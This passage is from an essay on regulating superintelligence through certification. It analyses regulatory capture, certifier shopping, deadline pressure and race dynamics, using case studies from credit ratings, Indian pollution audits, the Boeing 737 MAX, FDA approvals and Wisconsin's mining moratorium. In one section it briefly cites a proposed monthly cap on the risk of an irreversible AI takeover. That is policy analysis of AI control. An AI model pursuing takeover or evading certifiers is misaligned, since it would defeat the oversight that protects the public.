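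A single private certifier might also do too little testing. Celik and Strausz (2026) find in *Informative Certification* that a profit-maximising monopolist makes full use of what sellers already know about their products but restricts the new data it provides on quality. Certifying superintelligence would require new data because developers might not know whether their own systems were safe.

Having several certifiers creates a different problem, because applicants can shop for the most favourable one. Before the 2008 financial crisis, an issuer of mortgage-backed securities typically paid a credit rating agency only if the agency published its rating, so the issuer could reject a bad rating and try another agency.

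*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) models this market with some investors who understand the agencies' conflict of interest and others who take ratings at face value. An agency inflates a rating when the fee exceeds the expected damage to its reputation. This is more likely in a boom, when more investors are trusting and failures are less common. Two agencies can leave the market worse off than one, even though two ratings contain more information, because the issuer can choose to publish only the better one. As evidence, the paper cites Becker and Milbourn's finding that the quality of corporate bond ratings fell as the agency Fitch became a stronger competitor.

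When applicants can shop among certifiers, each extra certifier gives an unsafe system another chance to pass by mistake, even if all of them are honest. Rival national certifiers create the same problem.

Bolton and colleagues recommend that issuers pay before they see the rating and that every rating become public. Paying in advance removes the agency's reward for a flattering rating, and disclosure stops the issuer from hiding less flattering ones. But an agency that has already been paid may put less effort into accuracy, so they also suggest that regulators oversee its methods.

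### Changing who pays the auditor

A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how much these arrangements can matter. The state required highly polluting factories to hire private auditors, who measured their pollution three times a year and reported to the regulator. Rules against cheating already required auditors to be recertified every two years, limited them to three years in a row at the same factory, and made false reports grounds for losing their licence. But factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one cost up to about 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

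*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year test of a different system, run with the regulator. The researchers randomly placed about half of 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat in the new system. They assigned auditors to these factories at random and paid the auditors 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, more accurate auditors also earned more.

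Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported that pollution was within the legal limit, often by giving a figure just below it. The new system reduced such reports by 23 percentage points, or 80%. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully under the new one. Average pollution at the factories in the new system fell by 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, which faced the harshest penalties.

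The economists introduced all the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. They do have non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped. They caution that the results may not apply to other industries.

The main difficulty in applying the Gujarat approach to AI is knowing what to measure. The Gujarat engineers knew this, so they could visit the same factory with the same kind of equipment and show that an auditor's figure was wrong. A second team could likewise repeat an AI safety test and catch a falsified result. But if nobody knows which tests reveal the danger, even honest auditors could run the wrong test and miss it.

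### When the applicant knows more

An applicant can influence the choice of tests without bribing anyone, because the certifier needs its help. *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes an approval system for frontier AI modeled on how the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft. A developer would first need permission to train a large model. During training, the regulator would list the requirements for release, and the developer would plan experiments to show that the model met each one. The two would write the plan together.

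Having the developer propose the tests is sensible because it knows its model best, but this also lets it choose tests that its system will pass. Suppose ten tests seem equally reasonable and the certifier wants three. The developer has privately tried all ten, and its system fails three of them. If the certifier chose at random, there would be a 71% chance of including at least one test that the system fails. If the developer proposes the three tests, it can avoid all the failures while submitting only genuine results.

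The first applicant can capture the certifier most easily, because the certifier has no earlier applications to compare and may not have published any criteria, as with drug-coated stents. Later applicants' data might reveal what the first applicant left out, but by then it would already have its licence.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

In December 2010 Airbus announced the A320neo, a more fuel-efficient version of its short-haul jet. Boeing responded the next year with the 737 MAX, an update of a plane first certified in 1967. The MAX had larger engines in a different position, which made it less stable in some conditions. Boeing therefore added software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which could push the plane's nose down without a command from the pilots. The plane had two sensors that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, but MCAS relied on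 only one of them.

The FAA certified the MAX in March 2017. On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia repeatedly triggered MCAS. The pilots countered it more than 20 times before the plane crashed, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, another faulty sensor reading triggered MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, which crashed and killed 157 people. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later.

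In *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure blamed the 737 MAX crashes on Boeing's faulty technical assumptions and lack of transparency, and on "grossly insufficient oversight" by the FAA. They attributed the FAA's failure to regulatory capture. Boeing responded that it had cooperated with the committee and "learned many hard lessons", according to Claims Journal's *Boeing, FAA Failures To Blame For 737 Max Crashes* (2020).

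The investigators traced pressure over costs and schedules to competition with the A320neo. Managers kept a countdown clock in a conference room, and in 2012 Boeing cut 2,000 hours from one type of electronics testing. Boeing also wanted to avoid a requirement that pilots train for the MAX in a simulator. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per plane if the FAA required this training, and the discounts could have totaled nearly $400 million. Managers rejected another airspeed indicator partly because of its cost and partly because it might have led to required simulator training.

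The committee criticised delegation, under which the FAA authorised Boeing employees to check compliance on its behalf. In 2013 one of them agreed to a plan to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system. Boeing staff feared that calling it a new function would mean more certification work and training. In 2016 an authorised employee raised concerns about faulty sensor data and about whether pilots could cope if MCAS activated repeatedly. Colleagues dismissed the concerns, and the employee didn't pass them to the FAA. In an internal survey that year, 39% of the authorised employees who responded said they felt undue pressure.

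FAA managers also overruled their own experts in Boeing's favour, including on lightning protection for a different plane, the 787. This is closer to the capture that Stigler described, since the managers were public officials rather than Boeing employees.

The third charge was poor disclosure. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected activation of MCAS and found the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes that pilots will respond within four seconds. At least four authorised employees knew about the test. Boeing wasn't required to tell the FAA about it, and the committee found no evidence that anyone did. In March 2016 Boeing managers approved a redesign that made MCAS more powerful at low speeds. Hours later, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed didn't learn of the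 redesign until after the first crash.

The committee didn't estimate how much each failure contributed, and the failures are hard to separate. Delegation would have done less harm if Boeing's authorised employees had reported their doubts. But even if the FAA had done all the checks itself, it would have needed Boeing to disclose the redesign and the simulator test. Even within Boeing, the chief project engineer approved the redesign without knowing that MCAS relied on one sensor or could activate repeatedly.

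In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information, gives the FAA more control over who acts on its behalf, and allows fines for supervisors who interfere with those people. The FAA must also check assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates decisions on critical design features.

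However, the law kept delegation. The FAA took over the final safety sign-off for each new MAX in 2019, but in September 2025 it let Boeing resume some of this work, with the company and the agency alternating weeks. It also renewed Boeing's broader delegated authority for three years from June 2025, so Boeing employees still do certification work for the agency in 2026.

The argument for delegation is that regulators need the industry's expertise. A regulator that refused the industry's help would have to hire many more specialists, and it would still know less about a new design than the people who made it. Delegation is also compatible with a good safety record. According to *Certified Safe*, US commercial aviation had only two deaths between 2010 and 2024, with more than ten million flights a year. But aircraft certifiers have decades of experience and many settled requirements, so they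 can delegate routine checks and do the unfamiliar ones themselves. With superintelligence, almost every check would be unfamiliar, so this approach would leave little to delegate.

### When a certified firm wants a stricter standard

A company that has already won approval may want a stricter standard for later applicants. Stigler expected established industries to prefer barriers to entry over subsidies, because subsidies attract new competitors.

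The US phase-out of older albuterol inhalers, which relieve asthma attacks, shows how a stricter rule can benefit companies that already meet it. The older inhalers used chlorofluorocarbons, gases that damage the ozone layer, and patients could buy cheap generic versions. Drug companies developed and patented inhalers with a different propellant. In 2005 the FDA ordered the older inhalers off the market by the end of 2008. GlaxoSmithKline, which made one of the replacements, supported the change.

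The FDA approved no generic version of the new inhalers until 2020. Anupam Jena and colleagues found in 2015 that the average amount privately insured patients paid per prescription rose from $13.60 in 2004 to $25 just after the ban. Companies with approved replacements gained from a rule that removed their cheaper competitors. This doesn't show that they captured the FDA, because the gases in the old inhalers did damage the ozone layer and governments had agreed internationally to phase them out.

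The first certified developer of superintelligence could similarly urge the certifier to demand more from its rivals. A stricter standard might be justified, since the certifier would probably have learned from the first application, but it would also make being first more valuable. In the earlier licence game, the first firm gained 70 and the second 10, after each paid 30 for its proof. If a stricter standard raised the second firm's cost to 50, that firm would no longer apply, because its licence would be worth only 40. The advantage of coming first would then rise from 60 to 70, and firms that foresaw this would have more reason to rush.

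### Who would audit frontier AI?

In July 2026 Illinois became the first US state to require annual independent audits of large frontier AI developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Gujarat's auditors were also formally independent, but they had reason to please their customers. AI auditors may too, if developers can choose them and negotiate their fees. Because there are only a few large developers to audit, an auditor that lost one as a customer could lose much of its income.

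Some AI evaluators avoid part of this conflict. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, says it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations. But it has accepted free access to models, and outside evaluators generally need a developer's permission to test an unreleased model. This gives developers some influence even over evaluators they don't pay. A legal duty to provide access would remove much of it.

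Assessors could also come from research centers that the US government already sponsors, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as Mingyan Liu proposes in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). These centers have secure facilities and experience in AI and cybersecurity. Their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from AI developers. Liu would have them act as outside assessors in the government's classified testing of AI models' hacking abilities, while federal agencies would keep the final decision.

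Liu's main concern is that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard in that testing and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside the agency can catch a mistake. The same concern would apply to a certifier of superintelligence that wrote its tests with the first applicant and then judged the results alone. An outside assessor could ask why the tests left something out, if it had the expertise to notice the omission.

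The research centers would face less pressure from developers than auditors who relied on developers for income. But the centers would still need developers to explain their systems, and they would depend on the government for money. The Defense Department, which would choose the centers under Liu's proposal, might want powerful AI quickly, so assessors could have a reason to please it even if they had no reason to favor developers.

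## Will the regulator hold its standard under pressure?

Even assessors with no stake in the outcome would have to decide when the evidence was good enough, and the people waiting could press them to decide early. The amount of evidence they received would depend partly on whether they were free to say "not yet".

*Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani, 2019) models an applicant that pays for research and a regulator that sees the results as they arrive. Both start with the same estimate of the chance that the product is good, then raise it after favourable results and lower it after bad ones. The applicant profits from approval whether or not the product is good. The regulator gains if it approves a good product and loses if it approves a bad one, and it can't undo an approval.

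The research ends when the chance that the product is good crosses one of two thresholds. The regulator approves once it is high enough, and the applicant gives up once it is too low to justify spending more. The regulator also has a break-even point, at which approving and rejecting are equally good. If the regulator gains 100 from approving a good product and loses 900 from approving a bad one, it breaks even at a 90% chance that the product is good (0.9 × 100 = 0.1 × 900).

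Suppose first that the applicant may apply only once and the regulator must then approve or reject. The applicant stops its research as soon as the chance of safety reaches 90%, the lowest level at which the regulator is willing to approve. On average, the regulator does no better with these approvals than it would by rejecting every application.

A regulator that can send the applicant away for more evidence will demand more than 90%, since the applicant pays for the research. But unless it can commit to a standard, it will be tempted to keep asking for more, and applicants who foresee this give up sooner. A regulator that can commit sets a lower standard, though still above the break-even point, so that applicants persist after a disappointing result, and both sides gain.

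The table illustrates this with a product that starts with a 50% chance of being good. In this example, neither side loses anything from delay, and research is expensive enough that an applicant aiming for 90% gives up if the chance falls to 10%.

| Regulator's position | Applicant gives up at | Regulator approves at | Chance of approval | Approved products that are bad | Regulator's average gain |
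|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must answer a single application | 10% | 90% | 50% | 10% | 0 |
| Commits to a standard | 17% | 99.5% | 40% | 0.5% | 38 |
| Can always ask for more | At once | Never | 0% | None approved | 0 |

The last row is extreme because asking for more evidence has no downside for this regulator, so it never stops asking. In the full model, delay has a downside, and an uncommitted regulator eventually approves, but at a higher standard than a committed one.

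So commitment in this model protects applicants from a regulator that keeps raising its demands. The main worry about a conditional ban is that the certifier will lower its demands, and the first row is more relevant to that. If a deadline or an impatient government forced the certifier to rule on the evidence in hand, it would be in much the same position as a regulator facing a single application. A developer could then stop testing once the certifier was barely willing to approve.

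In this small example, strictness leads applicants to abandon more good products, 21% when the regulator commits to a 99.5% standard compared with 10% when it must answer a single application. Henry and Ottaviani find that if research is expensive enough, letting the applicant decide when to stop researching is better for the two sides combined. Their total counts a dollar of the applicant's profit the same as a dollar of public benefit, which is a questionable way to judge a technology that might kill people who never agreed to the risk.

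Andrew McClellan has studied a regulator whose standard can depend on how the research has gone. In his model, the best policy is to lower the standard gradually when results are bad, though never below the break-even point, so that the applicant doesn't give up. That may be sensible for an ordinary drug, but for superintelligence it would mean requiring less proof from developers whose results looked worse.

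If a false approval would be a million times worse than a correct approval would be good, approval breaks even when the probability that the system is safe is about 99.9999%, so even the weakest of these arrangements requires a great deal of evidence. But this holds only if the certifier counts the full loss when deciding. Officials don't personally bear most of the harm from a bad decision, so they need another reason to take it into account.

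### Reputation and deadlines

The political scientist Daniel Carpenter thinks the FDA holds its standard mainly to protect its reputation. Doctors, courts and companies defer to the agency because they believe it protects patients, and a dangerous approval puts that deference at risk. The belief owes much to thalidomide, a sedative that caused thousands of severe birth defects in other countries. An FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, had repeatedly declined to approve it, and in 1962 Congress gave the agency much stronger powers. During the race for a Covid vaccine in 2020, the FDA kept its requirement for two months of follow-up despite White House objections.

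An agency can also get a reputation for being slow. In 1988, AIDS activists protested at the FDA's headquarters to demand faster access to drugs. Four years later, Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act, under which companies pay fees for reviews and the FDA commits to deciding most applications by a deadline. By 2008, the fees covered about half of the $680 million the agency spent on reviewing new drugs.

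*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) explains why such a deadline could lower the quality of decisions. Everyone can see when an agency misses a deadline, and the agency is certain to lose funds soon afterward. Damage from a bad approval is uncertain and hard to measure, and it may take years to appear.

The deadlines clearly changed when the FDA approved drugs. Priority drugs have a six-month deadline, and one still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month as in the fourth. By the eighth month the rate had fallen to a twelfth of its peak. Before the law there was no such peak. Standard drugs originally had a 12-month deadline, and their approvals peaked in the twelfth month. After Congress shortened the deadline to ten months in 1997, the peak moved to the tenth. It is hard to explain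 that shift by anything other than the deadline.

Whether the hurry made drugs more dangerous is much less certain. Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported in 2008 that 14% of drugs approved just before a deadline later had severe safety problems, compared with 3% of other drugs. They counted a problem as severe if the drug left the market or received a "black box" warning, the FDA's strongest. The agency replied that it couldn't reproduce the numbers. One of its officials, Douglas Throckmorton, also said that the FDA approves the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*. If so, approval near a deadline is normal and is weak evidence that the FDA rushed.

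Carpenter admitted to leaving out four or five black-box warnings but said that the FDA's records had missed many too. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reported corrected figures of 15% for the 88 drugs approved near a deadline and 5% for the 226 others. These are about 13 and 11 drugs respectively, so a few disputed cases can noticeably change the percentages.

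The 2012 study of 337 drugs found the same pattern. Drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had 3.3 times the odds of a later black-box warning and 6.9 times the odds of a safety withdrawal, compared with other drugs. The comparison group included drugs approved after the deadline, which had taken even longer to review. This is evidence against the explanation that difficult drugs simply use up all the available time. Carpenter and colleagues suspect that the damage happens at the end of a review, when staff settle the warnings on the label and the plans for managing risks.

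Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli re-examined the question with what they describe as a cleaned data set and more control variables, and found the link "neither robust nor statistically significant". Nardinelli was an FDA economist, so both sides had a stake in this dispute. The bunching is well established, and its effect on safety is plausible but unproven.

Some independent support comes from a rise in drug approvals before dates that nobody set as deadlines. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) examined approvals in the United States, Europe, China, Japan and South Korea. About 19% of them came in December, more than double the average for other months. Approvals also rose at the ends of months and before national holidays. American approvals jumped in the week before Thanksgiving and Asian ones in the week before Lunar New Year, but not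 the other way round.

Drugs approved in these surges had more reported side effects afterwards, including deaths. They weren't chemically more novel than other drugs, and companies didn't seem to be timing their applications to get a December decision. The December surge was larger in years when the regulator had approved few drugs before then, and the drugs approved in those Decembers had even more reported harms. Cohen and colleagues think officials were trying to finish pending applications. They estimate that the surges led to 1,400 to 9,000 additional deaths a year, though they can't count the patients who benefited from getting a drug sooner.

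An official in a hurry could reject applications as easily as approve them. Cohen and colleagues suggest that officials lean towards approval because the number of drugs approved is visible immediately, and because companies and patient groups both campaign for approval. A certifier of superintelligence might feel less of this pressure, since it would have few applications and no annual approval total to improve. But the public would still see each month of refusal and not the accident it prevented.

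### Changing what counts as proof

A regulator under pressure can lower its standard without saying so by accepting a different kind of evidence. In March 2019 the drug company Biogen stopped two large trials of the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab after an interim analysis suggested that they would fail. It later reported that fuller data showed a benefit at a high dose in one trial but none in the other. In November 2020 the FDA asked 11 outside advisers whether the favourable trial could serve as primary evidence that the drug worked. Ten said no and one was uncertain.

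The FDA approved aducanumab anyway, on 7 June 2021. It used accelerated approval, which allows a drug to qualify based on its effect on a measure that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit. Aducanumab removed amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's, and the FDA accepted this in place of convincing evidence that the drug slowed cognitive decline. Three of the advisers resigned. Congressional investigators later criticised the agency for working unusually closely with Biogen during the review.

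Patients had strong reasons to want aducanumab, as no new type of Alzheimer's treatment had reached the American market since 2003. In a large trial in 2022, a similar drug, lecanemab, removed amyloid and modestly slowed decline, which makes the FDA's reasoning look somewhat better in hindsight but doesn't show that aducanumab itself worked.

A second decision-maker limited the consequences. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, agreed to pay for aducanumab only in clinical trials, and few patients ever took it. Biogen announced in January 2024 that it would stop selling the drug, and said the decision was unrelated to safety or effectiveness.

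A certifier that couldn't examine the banned system would have to rely on substitute measures from the start, such as good behaviour in smaller models or a method that seems to reveal what a model is planning. If an applicant failed on one measure, someone could nearly always defend using another. Once a developer had permission to build the system, no insurer would act as a check on it to protect the public.

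### Reviews in one or two months

In June 2025 the FDA announced national priority vouchers, which promised selected companies a decision within one or two months instead of the usual six to ten. A drug could qualify by meeting one of five national priorities, including affordability and moving production to the United States as well as medical need. The FDA's *Commissioner's National Priority Voucher (CNPV) Pilot Program* states that the scientific and legal standards for approval are unchanged and that the usual reviewers form their own recommendations. They then discuss the drug with a panel of senior agency leaders.

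The FDA awarded 22 vouchers between October 2025 and May 2026. In a filing opposing the programme, the Center for Science in the Public Interest (CSPI, 2026) calculated that the first seven approvals came an average of 102 days after the FDA announced the voucher. The gaps ranged from three to 189 days, and only two were under two months. They differ from review times because a company could file its application before or after receiving the voucher. In March 2026, *This Week at FDA* (Eglovitch, 2026) reported doubts about whether the speeds claimed by FDA commissioner Marty Makary were accurate.

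Political influence is easier to see in the choice of drugs for vouchers than in approval decisions. Ten of the 22 vouchers went to companies that had made pricing deals with the White House. On 18 April 2026 President Trump ordered the FDA to give vouchers to suitable psychedelic drugs, and six days later the agency announced three. CSPI also cites news reports that Sanofi asked to leave the programme after a political appointee intervened in its review.

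Reviewing one drug quickly also took staff time from others. The FDA's dermatology staff reportedly had to work only on bitopertin, a voucher drug for a blood disorder, and still asked for an extension. CSPI lists bitopertin as not approved, which is some evidence that a voucher didn't guarantee approval. It is too soon to know whether the approved voucher drugs are less safe. CSPI cites a study of drugs approved between 1997 and 2014, in which those from the FDA's older fast-track programmes had 38% more safety-related label changes than others. Such drugs often treat serious diseases, for which the FDA knowingly accepts more uncertainty, so haste may explain only part of the difference.

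Makary left the FDA in May 2026, and the agency has awarded no vouchers since. *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* (Liu, 2026) reported in November that the agency had quietly shelved the programme. The health department maintains that the pilot is continuing, according to *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program* (McGovern, 2026).

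A commissioner could introduce the vouchers within months, without Congress, and they seem to have lapsed just as easily. Likewise, a certifier whose procedures depended on its director could end up with less time to apply its written standard, even if the standard itself stayed the same.

### The cost of waiting

Pressure to approve is sometimes legitimate, because a standard can be too strict. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that the American standard for new drugs had been too strict since 1962, when Congress began to require proof that a drug was effective as well as safe. The number of new drugs fell by more than half. Peltzman found little sign that the law had kept out many ineffective drugs, and concluded that patients had lost more than they gained from it.

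Critics answered that the number of new drugs had started to fall before 1962 and that it fell in other countries too, so the law can't be responsible for the whole decline. A simple count also gives a minor variation on an old drug the same weight as a breakthrough. These objections weaken Peltzman's estimate but don't refute the underlying point that people who die for lack of a drug are much harder to identify than people killed by one.

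Faster approval can sometimes be safe. ITIF's *Streamlining Drug Approvals Without Compromising Safety* (2025), a brief from a technology think tank, draws on research into the FDA's breakthrough designation, which gives companies with promising drugs closer advice from agency staff. Drugs with the designation got through late-stage trials faster, with little or no difference in safety afterwards. Better communication about which evidence the agency wanted saved the time, so the finding supports clear criteria more than weaker ones.

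In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Bostrom (2026) applies Peltzman's argument to superintelligence, where many more lives are at stake. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence that cured disease and ageing might save most of them. Bostrom compares building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

Suppose that people alive today have 40 more years on average, and that a successful superintelligence would extend this to 1,400, the life expectancy of someone who permanently kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. If x is the chance that the superintelligence kills everyone, launching it at once would increase average remaining life when (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, or when x is below 97%. This limit depends heavily on curing ageing. If the technology added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

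The comparison is between launching now and never launching, but a conditional ban is a choice to wait. Bostrom also calculates how long a delay is worthwhile if safety research steadily reduces the risk. It is usually a few years at most, unless the risk is very high and progress is slow. A long wait is unnecessary if progress is very fast and useless if it is very slow.

In a rough calculation, whether waiting a year improves someone's chance of survival depends on how much that year's research would cut the risk from launching. People with an average of 40 years left, at a constant death rate, have a 2.5% chance of dying each year. If the risk from launching today is 20%, someone alive now has an 80% chance of surviving the launch. If a year of research would cut the risk to 17%, the chance of surviving both the year and the launch is 80.9% (0.975 × 0.83), so waiting is slightly better.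 If it would cut the risk only to 19%, the chance is 79.0%, and waiting is worse.

But 170,000 deaths a day is only about 0.8% of the world's population a year, because most people are still far from old age. At that rate, even the smaller improvement justifies the wait (0.992 × 0.81 = 80.4%). Assuming a constant death rate overstates deaths in the first years of delay by a factor of about three.

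Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book calls for a global halt, think disaster is almost certain if anyone builds superintelligence soon, which would put the risk above even Bostrom's 97%. Other supporters of a ban could accept Bostrom's arithmetic but object that it counts only people who are already alive, when extinction would also prevent every later generation from existing. Bostrom leaves that view for future work, but notes that in an earlier paper he found that very long delays can be best if future people count and the delay lowers the risk of extinction.

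A patient who chooses surgery accepts the risk for themselves, while a certifier would be accepting it for everyone, including healthy young people who have less to gain from hurrying. Even so, if a certifier refused a system that its developer credibly expected to cure cancer, dying patients and their families would have strong reason to campaign against the decision, and they would be easier to sympathise with than a statistical risk.

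Bostrom favors developing the capability quickly and then pausing briefly before using it fully, when researchers could study the real system. A ban on development would forbid this. But his approach suggests that pressure on a certifier would probably be greatest at that late stage, when a finished system was ready to use and the promised benefits no longer seemed hypothetical.

### When a rival country moves ahead

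A government might also tell its certifier to lower its standard because another country is about to win the race. The country that is behind may have the most reason to take this gamble. Suppose it has a 10% chance of winning if it develops carefully. Cutting safety would raise this to 40%, but with a 20% chance of a disaster that leaves it with nothing. Winning is worth 100. If losing is worth 20, careful development yields 28 on average (0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 20) and the gamble yields about 42 (0.8 × (0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 20)). If losing is worth 80, careful development yields 82 and the gamble about 70.

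A leader with a 90% chance of winning would have little to gain by gambling at either value. In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe model technology races between states and examine when a laggard takes more risk. In the example above, the laggard's choice depends on how badly it expects to be treated if it loses. A leader could make its rival more careful by credibly promising to share the benefits.

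Some proposals include rules for loosening the standard. In the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, the government would initially cap each company's assessed risk at the level America could achieve alone. It could then tighten the cap if China adopted similar rules and relax it if China accelerated.

The AI Futures Project gives the example of a limit of roughly 1% a month on the risk of an irreversible AI takeover. With three companies at that limit, the total risk reaches 40% after about 17 months. At 2% a month, it would reach 64% in the same time, although a looser limit would presumably also shorten the period. The project calls the 1% limit enormously high and compares it with aviation, where the FAA allows a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. The project also expects companies to press the assessors to find their systems safe.

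An adjustable limit gives China a reason to regulate, because the United States would then show restraint too. But it works badly if the two governments misjudge each other. Suppose both begin at 1% a month and take turns matching what they think the other allows, but each overestimates it by 20%. After four adjustments the limit has doubled, although neither country wanted to go first. Companies would have reason to encourage such overestimates, since evidence of a Chinese surge would entitle them to a looser limit.

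Holding the standard may also set the United States back less against China than it appears to. The AI Futures Project argues that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too, because the Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and less advanced algorithms to steal. This argument is more convincing while the United States leads. A rival with a strong research programme of its own would depend less on what it could copy.

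Companies have made similar exceptions to their own rules. OpenAI's revised Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling severe risks, published in April 2025, allowed it to adjust its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it didn't meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to stay more protective than the other developer.

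These conditions are stricter than matching a rival. But if every developer promised only to stay somewhat safer than the least careful one, the least careful one would in effect set the standard for the rest. A certifier could refuse to count a rival's conduct as evidence, since a reckless release elsewhere does not make an applicant's system safer. The certifier's government might still overrule it because it judged losing the race to be the greater danger, and a safety body would have no special authority on that question.

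## How have earlier bans that awaited proof of safety ended?

A government that finds its certifier too strict can also repeal the ban. In 2017, Wisconsin repealed a law that had required mining companies to point to a clean mine before they could open a new one. Four other restrictions had similar conditions: California's bar on new nuclear plants, a pause in recombinant DNA research, an international agreement among scientists not to edit heritable human genes, and the wait for rules on deep-sea mining. They differ in what proof they required, who judged it, whether anyone tried to be first, and whether the proof ever came.

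### Wisconsin's search for a clean mine

Many metals occur in sulfide minerals, which form sulfuric acid when mining exposes them to air and water. The acid and dissolved metals can poison streams. The Wisconsin Legislature's *1997 Wisconsin Act 171* (1998) barred the state from permitting a sulfide mine until it had verified that one such mine in the United States or Canada had operated for ten years without polluting water, and that one had been closed for ten years without polluting water. The law passed by 29 votes to 3 in the state Senate and 91 to 6 in the Assembly, according to the Sierra Club's *A Briefing Paper on Why Wisconsin’s Mining Moratorium Law Should Be Preserved*.

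According to the Wisconsin Department of Natural Resources' *1997 Act 171*, the applicant supplied the evidence and the state's environmental regulator checked it, but an administrative law judge would make the final decision. Later applicants could have cited the same mines, so the first successful applicant would have done much of the work for its rivals, as under a general lifting of the ban.

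Legislators had rejected several amendments that would have required the example mines to have geology similar to that of the proposed mine. Citizens later petitioned for a rule requiring similar surroundings and requiring a single mine to pass both tests. The department's board refused in December 1999 because the law as written required neither.

Only one company seriously tried to meet the condition. Nicolet Minerals wanted to mine zinc, copper and lead near Crandon, and in January 1999 it named three mines as examples. The McLaughlin gold mine in California was still operating, while the Cullaton Lake gold mine in northern Canada had closed in 1985 and the Sacaton copper mine in Arizona in 1984. The company meant Sacaton to pass both tests. But Sacaton is in a desert that gets about 9 inches of rain a year, and a former mine in northern Wisconsin gets about 34. Clean water at Sacaton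 would therefore have been weak evidence about Crandon.

Department staff visited all three mines and met the regulators responsible for them. In May 2002 they told the company that Sacaton did not qualify. They had no reason to believe the mine had caused pollution, but there was "simply not enough information" about the years after it closed in 1984, when nobody knew that Wisconsin would later want the records.

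The state never ruled on the other two. In 2003 two neighbouring tribes that opposed the mine bought Nicolet Minerals for $16.5 million and said they would withdraw its application, according to ICT's *Proposed mine plans thwarted*.

Probably no mine would have passed. *The Minnesota Prove It First Bill and the Myth of Sulfide Ore* (Emerman, 2023) reviews eight mines that people proposed while the law was in force, and finds contamination or too little monitoring at every one. For example, the lakes in the old pits at Sacaton and Cullaton Lake had turned acidic. Emerman wrote the report for a group campaigning for a similar law in Minnesota, and seems to apply a stricter test than Wisconsin's. The Wisconsin law required monitoring data that showed no significant pollution, but it otherwise counted damage as pollution only if a legal proceeding or settlement had established a violation.

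This definition mattered for Wisconsin's Flambeau mine. *Wisconsin Legislators Propose to Repeal State Metallic Mining “Moratorium”* (Bower, 2017) describes how supporters of repeal offered the mine as proof that clean mining was possible. Flambeau had operated for only four years, so it could have passed only the test for closed mines. Copper and zinc had contaminated a nearby stream, and in 2012 a federal judge found that the mining company had violated the Clean Water Act 11 times. An appeals court reversed the decision the next year because the state had led the company to believe its mining permit was sufficient. A stream could therefore be polluted while the company had no violation on its record. A certifier that relies on official findings from elsewhere has the same weakness, because a lenient regulator makes few such findings.

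Governor Scott Walker, who had voted for the law in 1998 as a legislator, signed its repeal in December 2017. Walker argued that mining technology had improved, according to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Gov Walker signs bill lifting mining moratorium* (2017). But regulators had never made a final finding that any applicant met the test. Three state senators who had backed the law in 1998 also voted to repeal it. No company had told the department that it wanted to build a mine, according to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Industry advocates laud legislatures repeal mining moratorium law*. However, lobbyists for Aquila Resources, which had mineral deposits in the state, called the law an "unnecessary roadblock".

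The repeal also loosened other safeguards. It ended the requirement that mining companies maintain a clean-up fund forever, according to the Wisconsin Legislative Council's *2017 Wisconsin Act 134*. Opponents could now cross-examine witnesses only after the department had decided on a permit. The repeal has not yet led to a mine. In July 2026 one company was drilling exploratory holes, and nobody had mined metal from sulfide ore in Wisconsin since 1997, according to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Mining Project in National Forest in Wisconsin Could Get Fast-Tracked Federal Permit* (2026).

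### California's wait for a waste site

In 1976 California barred new nuclear plants until its Energy Commission finds that a federal agency has approved a demonstrated way to permanently dispose of high-level nuclear waste. The disposal site need not exist yet. Either house of the legislature then has 100 legislative days to reject the finding, according to LegalFix's *Section 25524.2* (2019). A related law has a similar condition about reprocessing used fuel.

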